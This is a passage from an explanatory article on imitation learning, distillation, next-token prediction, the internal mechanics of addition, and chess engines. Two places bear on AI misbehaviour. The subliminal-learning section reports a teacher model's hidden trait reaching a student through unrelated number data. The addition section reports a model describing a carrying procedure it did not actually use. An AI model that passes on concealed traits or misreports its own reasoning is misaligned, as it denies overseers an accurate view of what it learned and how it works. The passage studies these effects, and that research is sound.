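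Another problem arises when the demonstrator knew something the learner can't see. Suppose a building has one door to the east and one to the west, and a dispatcher phones the driver before each delivery to say which to use. The recorded demonstrations don't include the call. If each door gets half the parcels, the policy learns to go east half the time and delivers half its parcels to the wrong door. More demonstrations make its estimate of 50% more precise but don't reduce the errors.

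Once the cart has started east, the policy treats its own guess as strong evidence that east is correct, because every recorded driver who went that way had good reason to. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) attributes the term "causal delusion" to Ortega and colleagues, who model such cases with a hidden cause that affects both the situation and the action. Corrections can reduce the false confidence, since a demonstrator would tell many of the carts going east to turn round. But the policy still needs the information from the phone call, or has to check one door and then try the other.

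The Super Mario experiment had this problem too. The planning program had access to the game's internal state and could simulate the future exactly, while the learner received only features of the image. The best player trained with DAgger covered about 3,000 of roughly 4,250 units of distance per stage. The missing information may explain part of the shortfall, though the player's simple classifiers probably contributed.

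### Doing better than the demonstrators

Copying usually stops near the demonstrator's level, because a perfect copy is only as good as the original. But a policy can do better by leaving out the demonstrator's random mistakes. If a cart's driver picks one of four directions at random on 10% of moves and otherwise goes the right way, the policy learns to give the right direction a probability of 92.5% and each of the others 2.5%. A cart that always takes the most likely move avoids these mistakes.

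The same idea works for groups. Language models have a setting called temperature, τ, that controls how random their choices are. The program raises each option's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose 40% of demonstrators choose the right move and 10% choose each of six wrong ones. A model that copies these frequencies is right 40% of the time at τ = 1 and 73% of the time at τ = 0.5. Near τ = 0 it is almost always right, because it almost always picks the most common move, as if the demonstrators had voted.

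Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a model can play chess better than the players it imitates. They trained small language models on the written moves of games from the website Lichess, each with a different cap on the players' ratings. At a temperature close to zero, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The model trained with a cap of 1500 didn't outperform the players it learned from.

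Most of the benefit came from a few positions. A low temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits with the fact that weak players often lose games through one serious blunder that most other players would have avoided.

The vote can beat the best demonstrator only if the temperature is low, because at τ = 1 the model only reproduces the average of its demonstrators, which can't be better than the best of them. The right move also has to be the most common one. If 40% of demonstrators make the right move and 60% make the same wrong one, lowering the temperature makes the model almost always wrong. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 1500 model failed because stronger players' mistakes vary less, and in common positions the choice of moves did become less varied as the rating limit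 rose. They also stress that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied voting and two other ways a model can outperform its demonstrators. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on invented facts written down by simulated experts. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly.

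A model can also benefit if people mostly write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about plumbing 30% of the time, and a plumber is the reverse. Each is right 60% of the time overall. If four-fifths of the writing on each subject comes from the person who knows it, a model that copies the mixture is right 78% of the time, even at τ = 1. If both people write equal amounts about each subject, this advantage disappears.

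Finally, a model may be able to combine facts from different experts. If one expert knows who invented a machine and another knows where that inventor was born, the model might name the birthplace of the machine's inventor, which neither expert could. Abreu and colleagues argue that this only works if the model can represent the facts in a common form and training favours combining them over memorising each answer separately.

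### The cost of demonstrations and corrections

The 15 rounds in the racing game produced about 15,000 corrections, or 50 minutes of driving at five steering commands per second. A real car would require more work, and labelling somebody else's driving is harder than driving. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) notes that people who give commands without being in control react late and then overcorrect. DAgger also requires them to label many situations that a good driver would never get into.

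Another approach is to let the learner drive while a person watches. The person takes over when the car is about to go wrong, brings it back to safety and returns control to the learner. The method learns from both the recovery and the timing of the takeover. It treats driving without an intervention as good enough and the situation just before a takeover as bad. In tests on a real and a simulated driving task, the learner learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples, or about one minute of expert control. This doesn't include the time the person spent watching, which could easily have been most of the work.

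In *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe expert demonstrations as expensive and difficult to scale, and correction during training as often unsafe or impractical. They combine a few expert demonstrations with many cheaper, imperfect ones. Software writes a short comment on each action, describing the progress of the task, whether the action was good and how to improve it. Training then favours actions that would receive the same comments as the expert's. This method outperformed earlier ones on eight simulated tasks. It reduces the need for experts but requires some hand design, because the comments come from rules about things like the gripper's distance from an object.

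### Language models as teachers

If the demonstrator is a model, it can label as many situations as the budget allows. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and the teacher can also be a search algorithm, as in chess. In the simplest form of distillation, a small language model learns to reproduce answers written by a larger one, which is behaviour cloning.

In 2023 Gudibande and colleagues studied small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters initially thought these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT, but more targeted tests showed that they had picked up its confident style and little of its knowledge, except on tasks that the training examples covered well. Later models have learned much more than style from their teachers, often by starting from a stronger base model and training on long worked solutions.

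Many developers now use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher assesses every token. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2026) gives the signal for token n as

Aₙ = log p_T(yₙ) − log p_S(yₙ)

where p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to the token, given everything before it. If the student gave a token 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, A is +1.10 and training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 50% and the teacher gives it 10%, A is −1.61.

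Like DAgger, this teaches the student what to do after its own mistakes, and *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) treats the two methods within one framework. This kind of training also scores every token separately instead of giving the whole answer one reward. According to *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the drawback is that the student is hardly penalised for never trying some of the teacher's solutions. If the teacher solves a problem in two ways and the student only ever uses one, the teacher's scores won't lead it to the other.

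Distillation can take much less computation than reinforcement learning. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) says that, according to the report on Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, distillation took about a tenth of the GPU-hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports replicating Qwen3's result at a fraction of the cost of reinforcement learning. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* gives figures of 1,800 GPU-hours for distillation and 17,920 for reinforcement learning to score about 70% on a mathematics competition. This is the same ratio that Hugging Face attributes to Qwen3, so the figures may be Qwen's own and not an independent measurement.

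Other results for on-policy distillation are less impressive. In the experiments in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, it took about 16 hours, compared with 14 for reinforcement learning. After distillation on passages of 128 tokens, average scores on multiple-choice tests were between 55.2% and 55.5%, whether the teacher or the student had written the text. This similarity makes sense if mistakes have little time to build up in short passages.

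*Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) found that each update takes slightly more computation than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the teacher is a larger model. But the student quickly learned to give shorter answers, like its teacher's, and each training step took less time after the initial stage.

*More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) examined self-distillation, in which a model acts as its own teacher, usually with extra information in its prompt. Over twelve settings, plain reinforcement learning averaged a score of 49.7 and took 837 GPU-hours. Four methods that added self-distillation averaged 39.5 to 46.5 and took 945 to 996 GPU-hours. One possible reason for the lower scores is that the teacher recommends steps based on information the student doesn't have.

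Comparisons can also leave out the computation used to train the teacher. In *RLiD* (2026), a student solved 57.9% of puzzles in a version of the number game Countdown after 2.7 GPU-hours of its own reinforcement learning. A student that first copied a trained teacher and then had 2.6 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning solved 70.2%, but the teacher's reinforcement learning had taken another 5.8 GPU-hours. Copying therefore saves computation only if several students share the teacher or the teacher already exists.

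The saving may also come later, when people use the distilled model. *MENTOR* (2025) describes distillation as a one-time process that replaces repeated use of a large model. Like a program that replaces a model's direct decisions, a distilled model produces a net saving only after enough uses.

### Traits that come with the skill

A student can learn more from its teacher than the skill its developers want. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a student that received no reward for doing the task learned its teacher's habit of reasoning more briefly, and its performance didn't suffer. The developers wanted that habit, but a student may also pick up habits they don't know about.

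In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. A prompt tells the teacher, for example, to be obsessed with cats, and the teacher then continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". The student trains only on these numbers, with no mention of cats. When the student is later asked about its favourite animal, it sometimes names cats, and it may even start talking like one.

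In the original experiments, the effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. This is probably because two models with the same starting weights respond similarly to small changes, so training the student to match the teacher's numbers also moves its weights towards the teacher's in other respects. Developers therefore can't rely on removing every mention of an unwanted trait from the teacher's outputs, and need to test the student for it as well.

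Researchers dispute how general the effect is. It has been reproduced with some open models, including one from Google's Gemma family. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The paper analyzes only open models. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes them, so outside researchers can't check whether LoRA explains those results too.

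## Learning to predict data

Behaviour cloning and distillation depend on someone choosing a good demonstrator. Pretraining uses text of all kinds, good and bad, and averages the imitation loss over all of it. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, write this average as

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to token xₜ, and T is the number of tokens. With logarithms to base 2 the result is in bits. A token that had a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one that had a probability of 1/8 costs 3.

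### What a sum is worth in bits

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu et al., 2023) uses the text "2534 + 7261 =" to show why prediction requires skills. Suppose each digit of the answer, 9795, is one token. A model that predicts only that four digits will follow gives each correct digit a probability of 10%, so its loss is 3.32 bits per digit, or 13.3 bits in total. A model that can add and gives each correct digit 99% has a total loss of 0.06 bits. Training also rewards partial skill, since a model that can only estimate the size of the answer might get the first two digits right and guess the others, for a loss of 6.6 bits.

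A procedure for adding works for all 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. Memorising the answers isn't practical, because most of those pairs will never appear in the training text.

The loss measures how well the model predicts what people wrote, which may not be the correct answer. If 5% of the sums in the training text have a misprinted last digit, the best prediction gives the correct last digit a probability of 95%. If every earlier sum in a pupil's exercise book leaves out the carry, the best prediction for the next sum is probably another wrong answer. So a model that can add may still write a wrong sum if the text so far makes one likely.

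### Frequent skills first

Michaud and colleagues suggest that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, which they call quanta, and that the model has either learned a given skill or not. Some skills help with prediction far more often than others. If the skills are in order of how often the text requires them, the frequency of skill number k is

pₖ ∝ 1 / k^(α + 1)

where α is a positive constant. Suppose that every skill saves the same number of bits each time it is useful, and that the model has learned the first n skills. The avoidable loss that remains comes from all the rarer skills. Adding up their frequencies gives a total roughly proportional to 1/n^α, so the loss falls smoothly although each skill arrives in one step.

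If each skill takes up the same number of weights, a model twice as large can hold twice as many skills. Michaud and colleagues measured how loss fell with size in Pythia, a family of open language models. They got an exponent of 0.083 for the six smallest models, but the seventh and largest didn't fit the trend. If the trend from the first six continued, halving the avoidable loss would take about 4,200 times as many weights.

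For data, the model assumes that a skill needs a minimum number of examples. Suppose the minimum is 10,000, and each use of the skill saves 13 bits, as in the sum above:

| The subtask occurs once in | Tokens that contain 10,000 examples | Examples in 300 billion tokens | Average saving per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 10 million | 300 million | 0.013 bits |
| 1 billion tokens | 10 trillion | 300 | 0.000000013 bits |

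The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, so they would have learned the first subtask very early and the second not at all. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, which would contain 36,000 examples of the rarer subtask. Repeating the same text doesn't help much. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) assumes in its version of the model that repeated passes create no new rare skills, since reading 300 examples ten times adds no new examples. It is much cheaper to write 10,000 good examples of the rarer subtask and train on those, which is imitation.

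To test whether learning separate skills could produce smooth loss curves, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with 500 subtasks of very different frequencies. In each subtask, a network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The network learned each subtask fairly suddenly and roughly in order of frequency, while its average loss fell smoothly. This shows that sudden gains on separate subtasks can produce a smooth curve, but the researchers had built those subtasks and their frequencies into the data. On real text, loss on a few tokens dropped at one model size, but loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, as if predicting them depended on several skills.

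Later work has kept the general idea and changed most of the details. In the original model, a skill that comes up a thousandth as often takes a thousand times as many training steps. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that this makes sense only for the simplest training method, in which the adjustments for a skill are proportional to its frequency. Most language models train with methods that enlarge small adjustments, so they may learn rare skills sooner. The paper's alternative "Domino" model, in which learning one skill sets off the next, seems to fit published results on training time better, although it also fails in some cases. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) found that a model can build up useful internal features for some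 time before its answers on a task suddenly improve.

Skills also depend on each other. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quantization model usually treats them as independent. According to the survey of earlier work in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), saved copies of language models from different stages of training show that the models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. This makes the task in the billion-token example easier to learn than its rarity suggests. Adding two 13-digit numbers may be extremely rare in text, but most of what it requires also occurs in shorter sums. This does not help a model learn a rare subtask that has nothing in common with frequent ones.

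### Copying an earlier pattern

Copying is one of the best-understood skills that language models learn from prediction. If a story has mentioned Marta Quill and the current word is "Marta", the next word is likely to be "Quill". Giving "Quill" a probability of 80%, instead of treating 50,000 words as equally likely, reduces the model's prediction loss on that word from 15.6 bits to 0.3 bits.

If "Marta Quill" appears in a text, a transformer can predict "Quill" the next time it reaches "Marta". It does this with two attention heads, components in different layers that bring information from earlier positions to the current one. The first head stores at each position which token came just before it, so the position of "Quill" carries the information "after Marta". When the model reaches "Marta" again, the second head, called an induction head, finds that position and raises the probability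 of "Quill". This also works on invented names and random strings, because the induction head matches tokens within the text regardless of what they mean.

Olsson and colleagues described these heads in 2022. Michaud and colleagues cite them as evidence for separate skills, because the heads appear in models of different sizes and form abruptly during training. They also form early, which fits the theory because nearly every page of text repeats something. Copying has limits. If the story also contains a Marta Stone, a simple induction head finds both surnames, and other parts of the model must help choose between them. If the text wrongly says that 17 + 25 is 43, the head will raise the probability of 43 the next time the sum appears.

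### How language models add

Researchers have given several accounts of how language models add. Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general procedure, with individual neurons responding to particular patterns in the numbers. For example, one neuron might boost all answers between 80 and 100, and another all answers ending in 5. Both would boost 95, though neither could single it out alone.

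Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in the same three models. They describe the internal representation of a number a as a combination of nine quantities: a itself, and a cosine and sine for each of four periods T:

cos(2πa / T), sin(2πa / T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair gives a position on a dial that makes one full turn every T numbers. The dial with T = 10 shows the last digit, and the one with T = 2 shows whether the number is even. To add 36 and 59, the model adds the angles. On the dial with T = 10, six tenths of a turn plus nine tenths is one and a half turns, which points to 5. On the dial with T = 100, 36 hundredths of a turn plus 59 hundredths is 95 hundredths, which points to 95.

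Several dials are useful because they fail in different ways. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the T = 100 dial, so an error of 2 degrees gives the wrong number. They are 36 degrees apart on the T = 10 dial, but 85, 95 and 105 share a position. Together the dials give an exact answer, and the plain number a helps to tell 95 from 195.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether a model uses this representation by giving it a different sum and replacing its representation of the first number with the one their formula gives for the first number of the original sum. In GPT-J, an open model from 2021, this had up to 86% of the effect of inserting the model's own representation of that number. A general statistical summary with the same number of quantities reached 74%. The formula did worse than that summary on multiplying by 1.5 and on dividing and rounding down, so the model probably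 represents numbers in other ways too.

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the model with a simplified version whose steps they could follow, and found two parallel paths. One estimates that the answer is somewhere around 92. The other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, as a school textbook would. The model reused parts of these paths in texts with no visible sum, such as references where the year follows from a journal's volume number.

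These accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. A neuron that favours answers ending in 5 can be described as a heuristic on its own or as part of a dial with its neighbours. The accounts also describe different models, at different levels of detail.

All of them differ from the procedure an engineer would write. Starting at the right, the exact rule adds two digits a and b and the carry c:

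digit = (a + b + c) mod 10
new carry = 1 if a + b + c ≥ 10, otherwise 0

This rule can be proved correct for numbers of any length in a few lines. The three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark studied got 77.2%, 80.5% and 98.0% of sums right when both numbers were below 100, so even the best one missed about 200 of the 10,000 possible sums. These models are small by present standards. Today's assistants add much better and can use a calculator, but there is no comparable proof that their weights produce correct sums.

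Writing from left to right makes addition harder for a language model. 4999 + 5000 is 9999, while 4999 + 5001 is 10000, so a change in the last digit of one number can change the first digit of the answer. The model has to work out all the carries before it writes anything. Researchers have made addition easier to learn by training models to write the answer from right to left.

### The right road at the first junction

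In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) studied a simple task that becomes unlearnable because of the order in which the model writes the answer. In the delivery cart example, suppose five corridors lead away from a depot, each with four numbered stops, the last of which is a door. The model receives a shuffled list of which stops are connected, along with the numbers of the depot and the right door, and has to write the route between them. The numbers are different every time.

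Only the first stop requires a decision. After that, each stop has a single onward connection, so the model can look up the next one in the list. During training the model always sees the correct earlier stops, and it quickly learns this lookup, which an induction head can perform. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's movements.

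The model still has to guess the first stop. To choose it correctly, the model would have to trace the corridor internally from the door back to the depot, and it gets credit only if every step is right. If each step had ten possible operations, only one in 1,000 combinations would work for three steps, and one in ten billion for ten steps. This resembles the cart's walled path, where nothing improved until the first complete success. Learning to predict the easier stops could have taught the model to trace corridors backwards one step at a time, but it already predicts them using the cheat.

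A model that guesses the first stop and looks up the others predicts 80% of the stops correctly when given the correct earlier ones, but only 20% of the routes it produces on its own lead to the right door. Bachmann and Nagarajan found this pattern in transformers and in Mamba, a different type of network. With d corridors, the models got about one route in d right, even after fitting 200,000 training examples perfectly. When the researchers supplied a random first stop, nearly all the models followed that corridor to its end, whether or not it led to the right door. Training on reversed routes solved the problem, because only one connection leads back from each stop.

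*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) disputes that this is a general flaw of next-token prediction. The paper confirms that the standard version fails even with nine stops in total and unlimited fresh examples. But small changes made the task learnable, such as hiding some of the earlier stops during training or replacing them with wrong ones. Without the correct previous stop, the model has to trace part of the route back from the door, and these shorter tasks prepare it for the full one. The results refute the claim that next-token prediction can't teach the task, but they don't show that it teaches it well, because success became less common with more or longer corridors.

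Another solution is to train models to predict several tokens at once, though they still write one token at a time when used. Huang and colleagues tested this on a version with two corridors. Ordinary training stayed at 50% accuracy, while training to predict the next two tokens reached 100% with half a million examples. The gain was smaller on Countdown, the number puzzle, where accuracy rose from 60% to 65% with seven predicted tokens. On a type of logic puzzle, accuracy rose from 10% to 87%. DeepSeek-V3 and other leading models have adopted this kind of training. However, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) warns that better behaviour doesn't guarantee a model has learned the rules of its environment, because it may have found new shortcuts.

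Whether a model can find routes also depends on where the map is stored. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, had a model memorise the connections of one huge fixed map during training, along with complete routes to some of the doors. The model then found routes to doors for which it had never seen a complete route, although it still learned by predicting one token at a time. Stops that were close together on the map had also become close together in the model's internal representations, so it could choose the first stop just by comparing distances. The researchers can't fully explain why this arrangement forms, since a plain list of connections would have fitted most of the training data equally well.

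Models that write out their reasoning can solve this more simply by first writing the route backwards from the door and then copying it in the right order. But the training data must contain such reasoning, or later training must lead the model to it.

### Orbits without gravity

In the path-finding task, the shortcut led to visibly wrong answers. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a transformer that learned to predict the positions of planets but still hadn't learned what one might have hoped. It was trained on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions, including in systems it hadn't seen.

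The simulated planets moved according to Newton's law of gravity, in which the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. Vafa and colleagues trained the model further to predict this force, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all wrong. Three didn't include the distance. When they gave another learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law every time.

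They found something similar in the board game Othello. Models that had learned to predict moves usually proposed legal ones. After further training to reconstruct the board, they often got some of the pieces wrong, but the wrong board allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The models had learned enough about the board to predict the next move. (Models trained on chess records raise the same question.)

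Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the model's failure to learn the law to how Vafa and colleagues had set it up. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training it treated neighbouring positions as unrelated. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise to the inputs during training, so that the model learned to tolerate its own small errors. When given 100 earlier positions, the new model represented the shape of each orbit almost perfectly but the force less well, because it was fitting ellipses, as the astronomer Kepler had done before Newton. When limited to the last two positions, it represented the force almost perfectly.

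Two positions are enough because, over a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 · current position − previous position + (force / mass) · Δt²

The two positions also give the planet's speed, so the model only has to calculate the force. But if each position has an independent error of 1 millimetre, the next position predicted this way has an error of about 2.2 millimetres. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out many of the errors, so the model that fitted ellipses made better predictions than the one that calculated forces.

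So a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that a model has learned the deeper explanation. The model learned Newton's method only after people who already knew the physics removed the information it needed for Kepler's. Liu and colleagues conclude that good prediction is necessary for understanding the mechanism but not sufficient. They also simplified the original task somewhat, and their way of finding the force inside the model requires knowing what to look for. The ellipse is good enough for predicting where a planet will be next month, but not if a force that no training example covers, such as thrust from a rocket engine, acts on the planet.

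### Predicting what an action will do

Text and orbits continue without any input from the model. A world model in the sense that matters for control also takes an action as input, and predicts

p(next observation | observations so far, action)

A model for the delivery cart could learn from old logs that going east adds one to the column number unless there is a wall. The data must include a variety of actions, because if no driver ever went near the staircase, the model's predictions about moves there will be guesses.

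Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues presented in 2025, used about 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play to learn a model that predicts how the game's picture changes in response to mouse and keyboard actions. The system then learned to imitate the players and to predict rewards for completing subtasks. Finally, reinforcement learning improved its policy inside the learned model, without any practice in the real game. The resulting policy found diamonds, which takes over 20,000 actions, in only 0.7% of attempts, but it was much more reliable at earlier steps such as making basic tools. Robots can use video predictors in a similar way.

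Dreamer 4 needed the rewards and the reinforcement learning because predicting the results of actions isn't enough to choose between them. A perfect model of the floor can predict that the cart will reach a wall if it goes east and a corridor if it goes north. These predictions are equally useful for reaching the door and for avoiding it, so something else has to supply the goal and compare the actions. In Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system from 2025 that generates a navigable scene from a description, the user can do both by steering through the scene.

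Including the goal in a pure predictor's input can improve its choices, but it doesn't ensure that the model always picks the best action. Suppose an engineer has a model continue the log of a successful delivery. At a certain junction, drivers go east half the time and north half the time, and 90% of those who go east succeed, compared with 30% of those who go north. Among successful deliveries, 75% went east, so the model goes east 75% of the time, which is better than the drivers' 50%. A program that compares the two success rates goes east every time. That comparison also fails, however, if the drivers who went east knew something that doesn't appear in the log, such as information from a phone call with the dispatcher.

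### Is text prediction imitation?

People wrote most of the text that a language model learns to predict, but predicting it can take more ability than any of the writers had. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the dangers of AI, argued in 2023 that describing the model as an imitator of people therefore underestimates its task. For example, a scientist who has done an experiment can easily write the results section of a paper, but to predict that section, a model would have to know how the experiment turned out. Some text also lists a scrambled code followed by the password that produced it. The writer calculated the code from the password, which is easy, but the model has to work out the password from the code, which may be practically impossible.

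Bachmann and Nagarajan cite a 2022 study by Shlegeris and colleagues in which language models predicted the next token of web text better than people did. They add that the models may have done better because of their broad general knowledge, and that the result is weak evidence about planning.

Yudkowsky's argument is about what a perfect predictor would need, and training may stop far short of that. A model that can't recover the password has a higher loss on that text but can still lower its loss elsewhere. The path-finding task has the same structure on a small scale. A program can easily write the route by tracing it back from the door, but predicting it from left to right is harder, and training didn't produce the extra ability this required. An ability may also stay hidden, because a good predictor continues a beginner's text with a beginner's mistakes. Later training then has to bring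 out the better answer.

Sutton made the opposite objection in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that language models imitate people by learning what a person would say, while an intelligent agent needs to learn what will happen. In his view, predicting the next token isn't a real goal because it has no effect on the world. Without a goal, no action is right or wrong, so nothing in the model's experience can correct it.

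Patel replied that prediction can give a system the knowledge it needs to start learning from experience. The cart that began with the right move 80% of the time shows why this matters, since it had successes to learn from immediately. Text also contains a lot of information about what happens in the world, such as test results, repair records and error messages, and each next token corrects the model's prediction, but the outcomes recorded there are the consequences of other people's actions. If a model suggests a repair and the machine still doesn't start, next-token training corrects the model only if somebody records the result and adds it to the training data.

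Sutton is right that pretraining contains no measure of whether an action succeeded. The objection is weaker for systems later trained with reinforcement learning, which adds such a measure. But even in most of these systems, the weights stop changing when people start to use them.

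## Chess: one subtask reached by all four routes

The recurring subtask in chess is choosing a move. A player picks one of perhaps 30 legal moves in a position, and does this a few dozen times per game. Developers have used hand design, search, imitation and prediction to build programs that choose moves. The programs' strength is unusually easy to measure because they can play one another.

### Elo ratings

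Chess players and chess programs have Elo ratings, which predict the score of a match. A win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. If one player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected share of the points is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points predicts a score of 64%, 200 points predicts 76%, and 400 points predicts 91%. Conversely, a score of S implies a lead of 400 · log₁₀(S / (1 − S)) points. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers maintain, give the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. The winner scores 58.5%, which implies a lead of only 60 points.

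The formula uses only differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating in a group wouldn't change any prediction. To get absolute numbers, somebody has to fix at least one player's rating, and different groups of players, or pools, have different fixed points. Time limits and starting positions also affect ratings. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) lists two ratings for a network by Ruoss and colleagues, 2895 against people in fast online games and 2299 in a tournament of chess programs. On a single scale, that 596-point gap would mean the higher-rated player should score 97% against the lower-rated one. Since both ratings belong to the same network, they can't be on the same scale.

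Ratings based on few games are also imprecise. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) gives error margins of about 70 points either way for 100 games and 30 for 1,000.

### Writing the evaluation by hand

A chess program that searches needs an evaluation to score the positions where the search stops. Engineers can write one as a sum of terms, for example 100 points for each pawn, 500 for each rook, 20 more for a rook on a file without pawns, and minus 40 for a king with no pawns in front of it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used this kind of evaluation. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes Deep Blue as combining a complex handwritten evaluation with alpha–beta pruning and other rules of thumb.

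Stockfish also relied on a handwritten evaluation until 2020. Experts wrote its terms, and the project tested changes by having versions of the program play each other. In 2020, the developers added a small neural network that could replace this evaluation while the search stayed the same. The network was trained to predict the scores that a moderately deep search had given to millions of positions. In two tests totaling 100,000 games, the project measured a gain of about 90 rating points.

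The gain came even though the program now examined roughly half as many positions per second. The network had learned to predict the result of a search, so its score for each position already reflected some of the moves that might follow. A chess move changes very few squares, so the developers limited the slowdown by having the program recalculate only part of the network after each move.

The networks kept improving. *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post that quotes the project's documentation, puts the handwritten evaluation about 250 rating points behind, an expected score of 19%. The developers deleted the handwritten evaluation in 2023, and Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces their reasons. It made up roughly a quarter of the program's code, and removing it weakened the program by only about two points in tests of 100,000 games each. By then Stockfish used it only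 when one side was far ahead in material, where its speed mattered more than its accuracy. The developers had kept it through five releases, hoping to get ideas from it for new network inputs or search improvements, but they never did.

Stockfish 16.1, the first release without the handwritten evaluation, added a second, smaller network for positions that are easily decided. Version 19 removed the smaller network because it was a weakness in some positions.

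The search is still handwritten. According to the project's explanation, Stockfish 15.1 considers as few as 1.5 moves per turn on average in deep searches, so looking 50 turns ahead (25 for each side) means examining about 640 million positions. With 30 moves to choose from, even perfectly ordered alpha–beta pruning would consider about 5.5 per turn. Stockfish considers fewer because it also has rules that discard unpromising moves and examine doubtful ones less deeply. Other rules follow important moves, such as checks, further. These rules are guesses, and Stockfish sometimes overlooks a short checkmate that plain minimax would have found.

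Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, is up to 44 points stronger than version 18. Its developers gave the network new inputs that describe pairs of pawns and removed redundant ones that describe threats. They trained it on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, a rival program. Leela's developers had also supplied billions of positions for Stockfish 14 in 2021, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. Stockfish combines a handwritten search and human-chosen inputs with an evaluation learned from another program.

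### AlphaZero's loop

Leela follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017 that started with only the rules of chess. AlphaZero's network has two outputs, a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the game's result. Training repeats four steps:

1. Search: in each position, run Monte Carlo tree search, guided by the current network.
2. Play: choose a move according to how many rounds of the search went to it, and continue until the game ends.
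3. Record: store every position with each move's share of the rounds and the final result.
4. Fit: adjust the network so that its probabilities match those shares and its estimate matches the result.

Apart from a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large, the loss for one position is

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

where z is the actual result and v the network's estimate of it, π(a) is the share of rounds that went to move a, and p(a) is the network's probability for that move. The second term is the imitation loss, with a spread of moves as the target instead of a single one. The demonstrator is the program's own search.

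In the earlier example of a tree search with 100 rounds, the network gave move A a probability of 60%, and the search used 80 rounds on it. Training therefore moves the network's 60% towards 80%. If the search had found a flaw in A, training would have lowered the probability instead. The next search from a similar position starts with better move probabilities, so it can use its rounds to look further ahead, and its results become a better training target for the network.

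A loop like this could also reinforce its own errors. The rules of chess provide a check, because they determine whether each game is a win, a loss or a draw, regardless of what the network predicted. Bhaskar and colleagues credit AlphaZero with showing that a network trained only through self-play could surpass the strongest programs with handwritten evaluations. Training required millions of games with a tree search at every move.

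### Copying people

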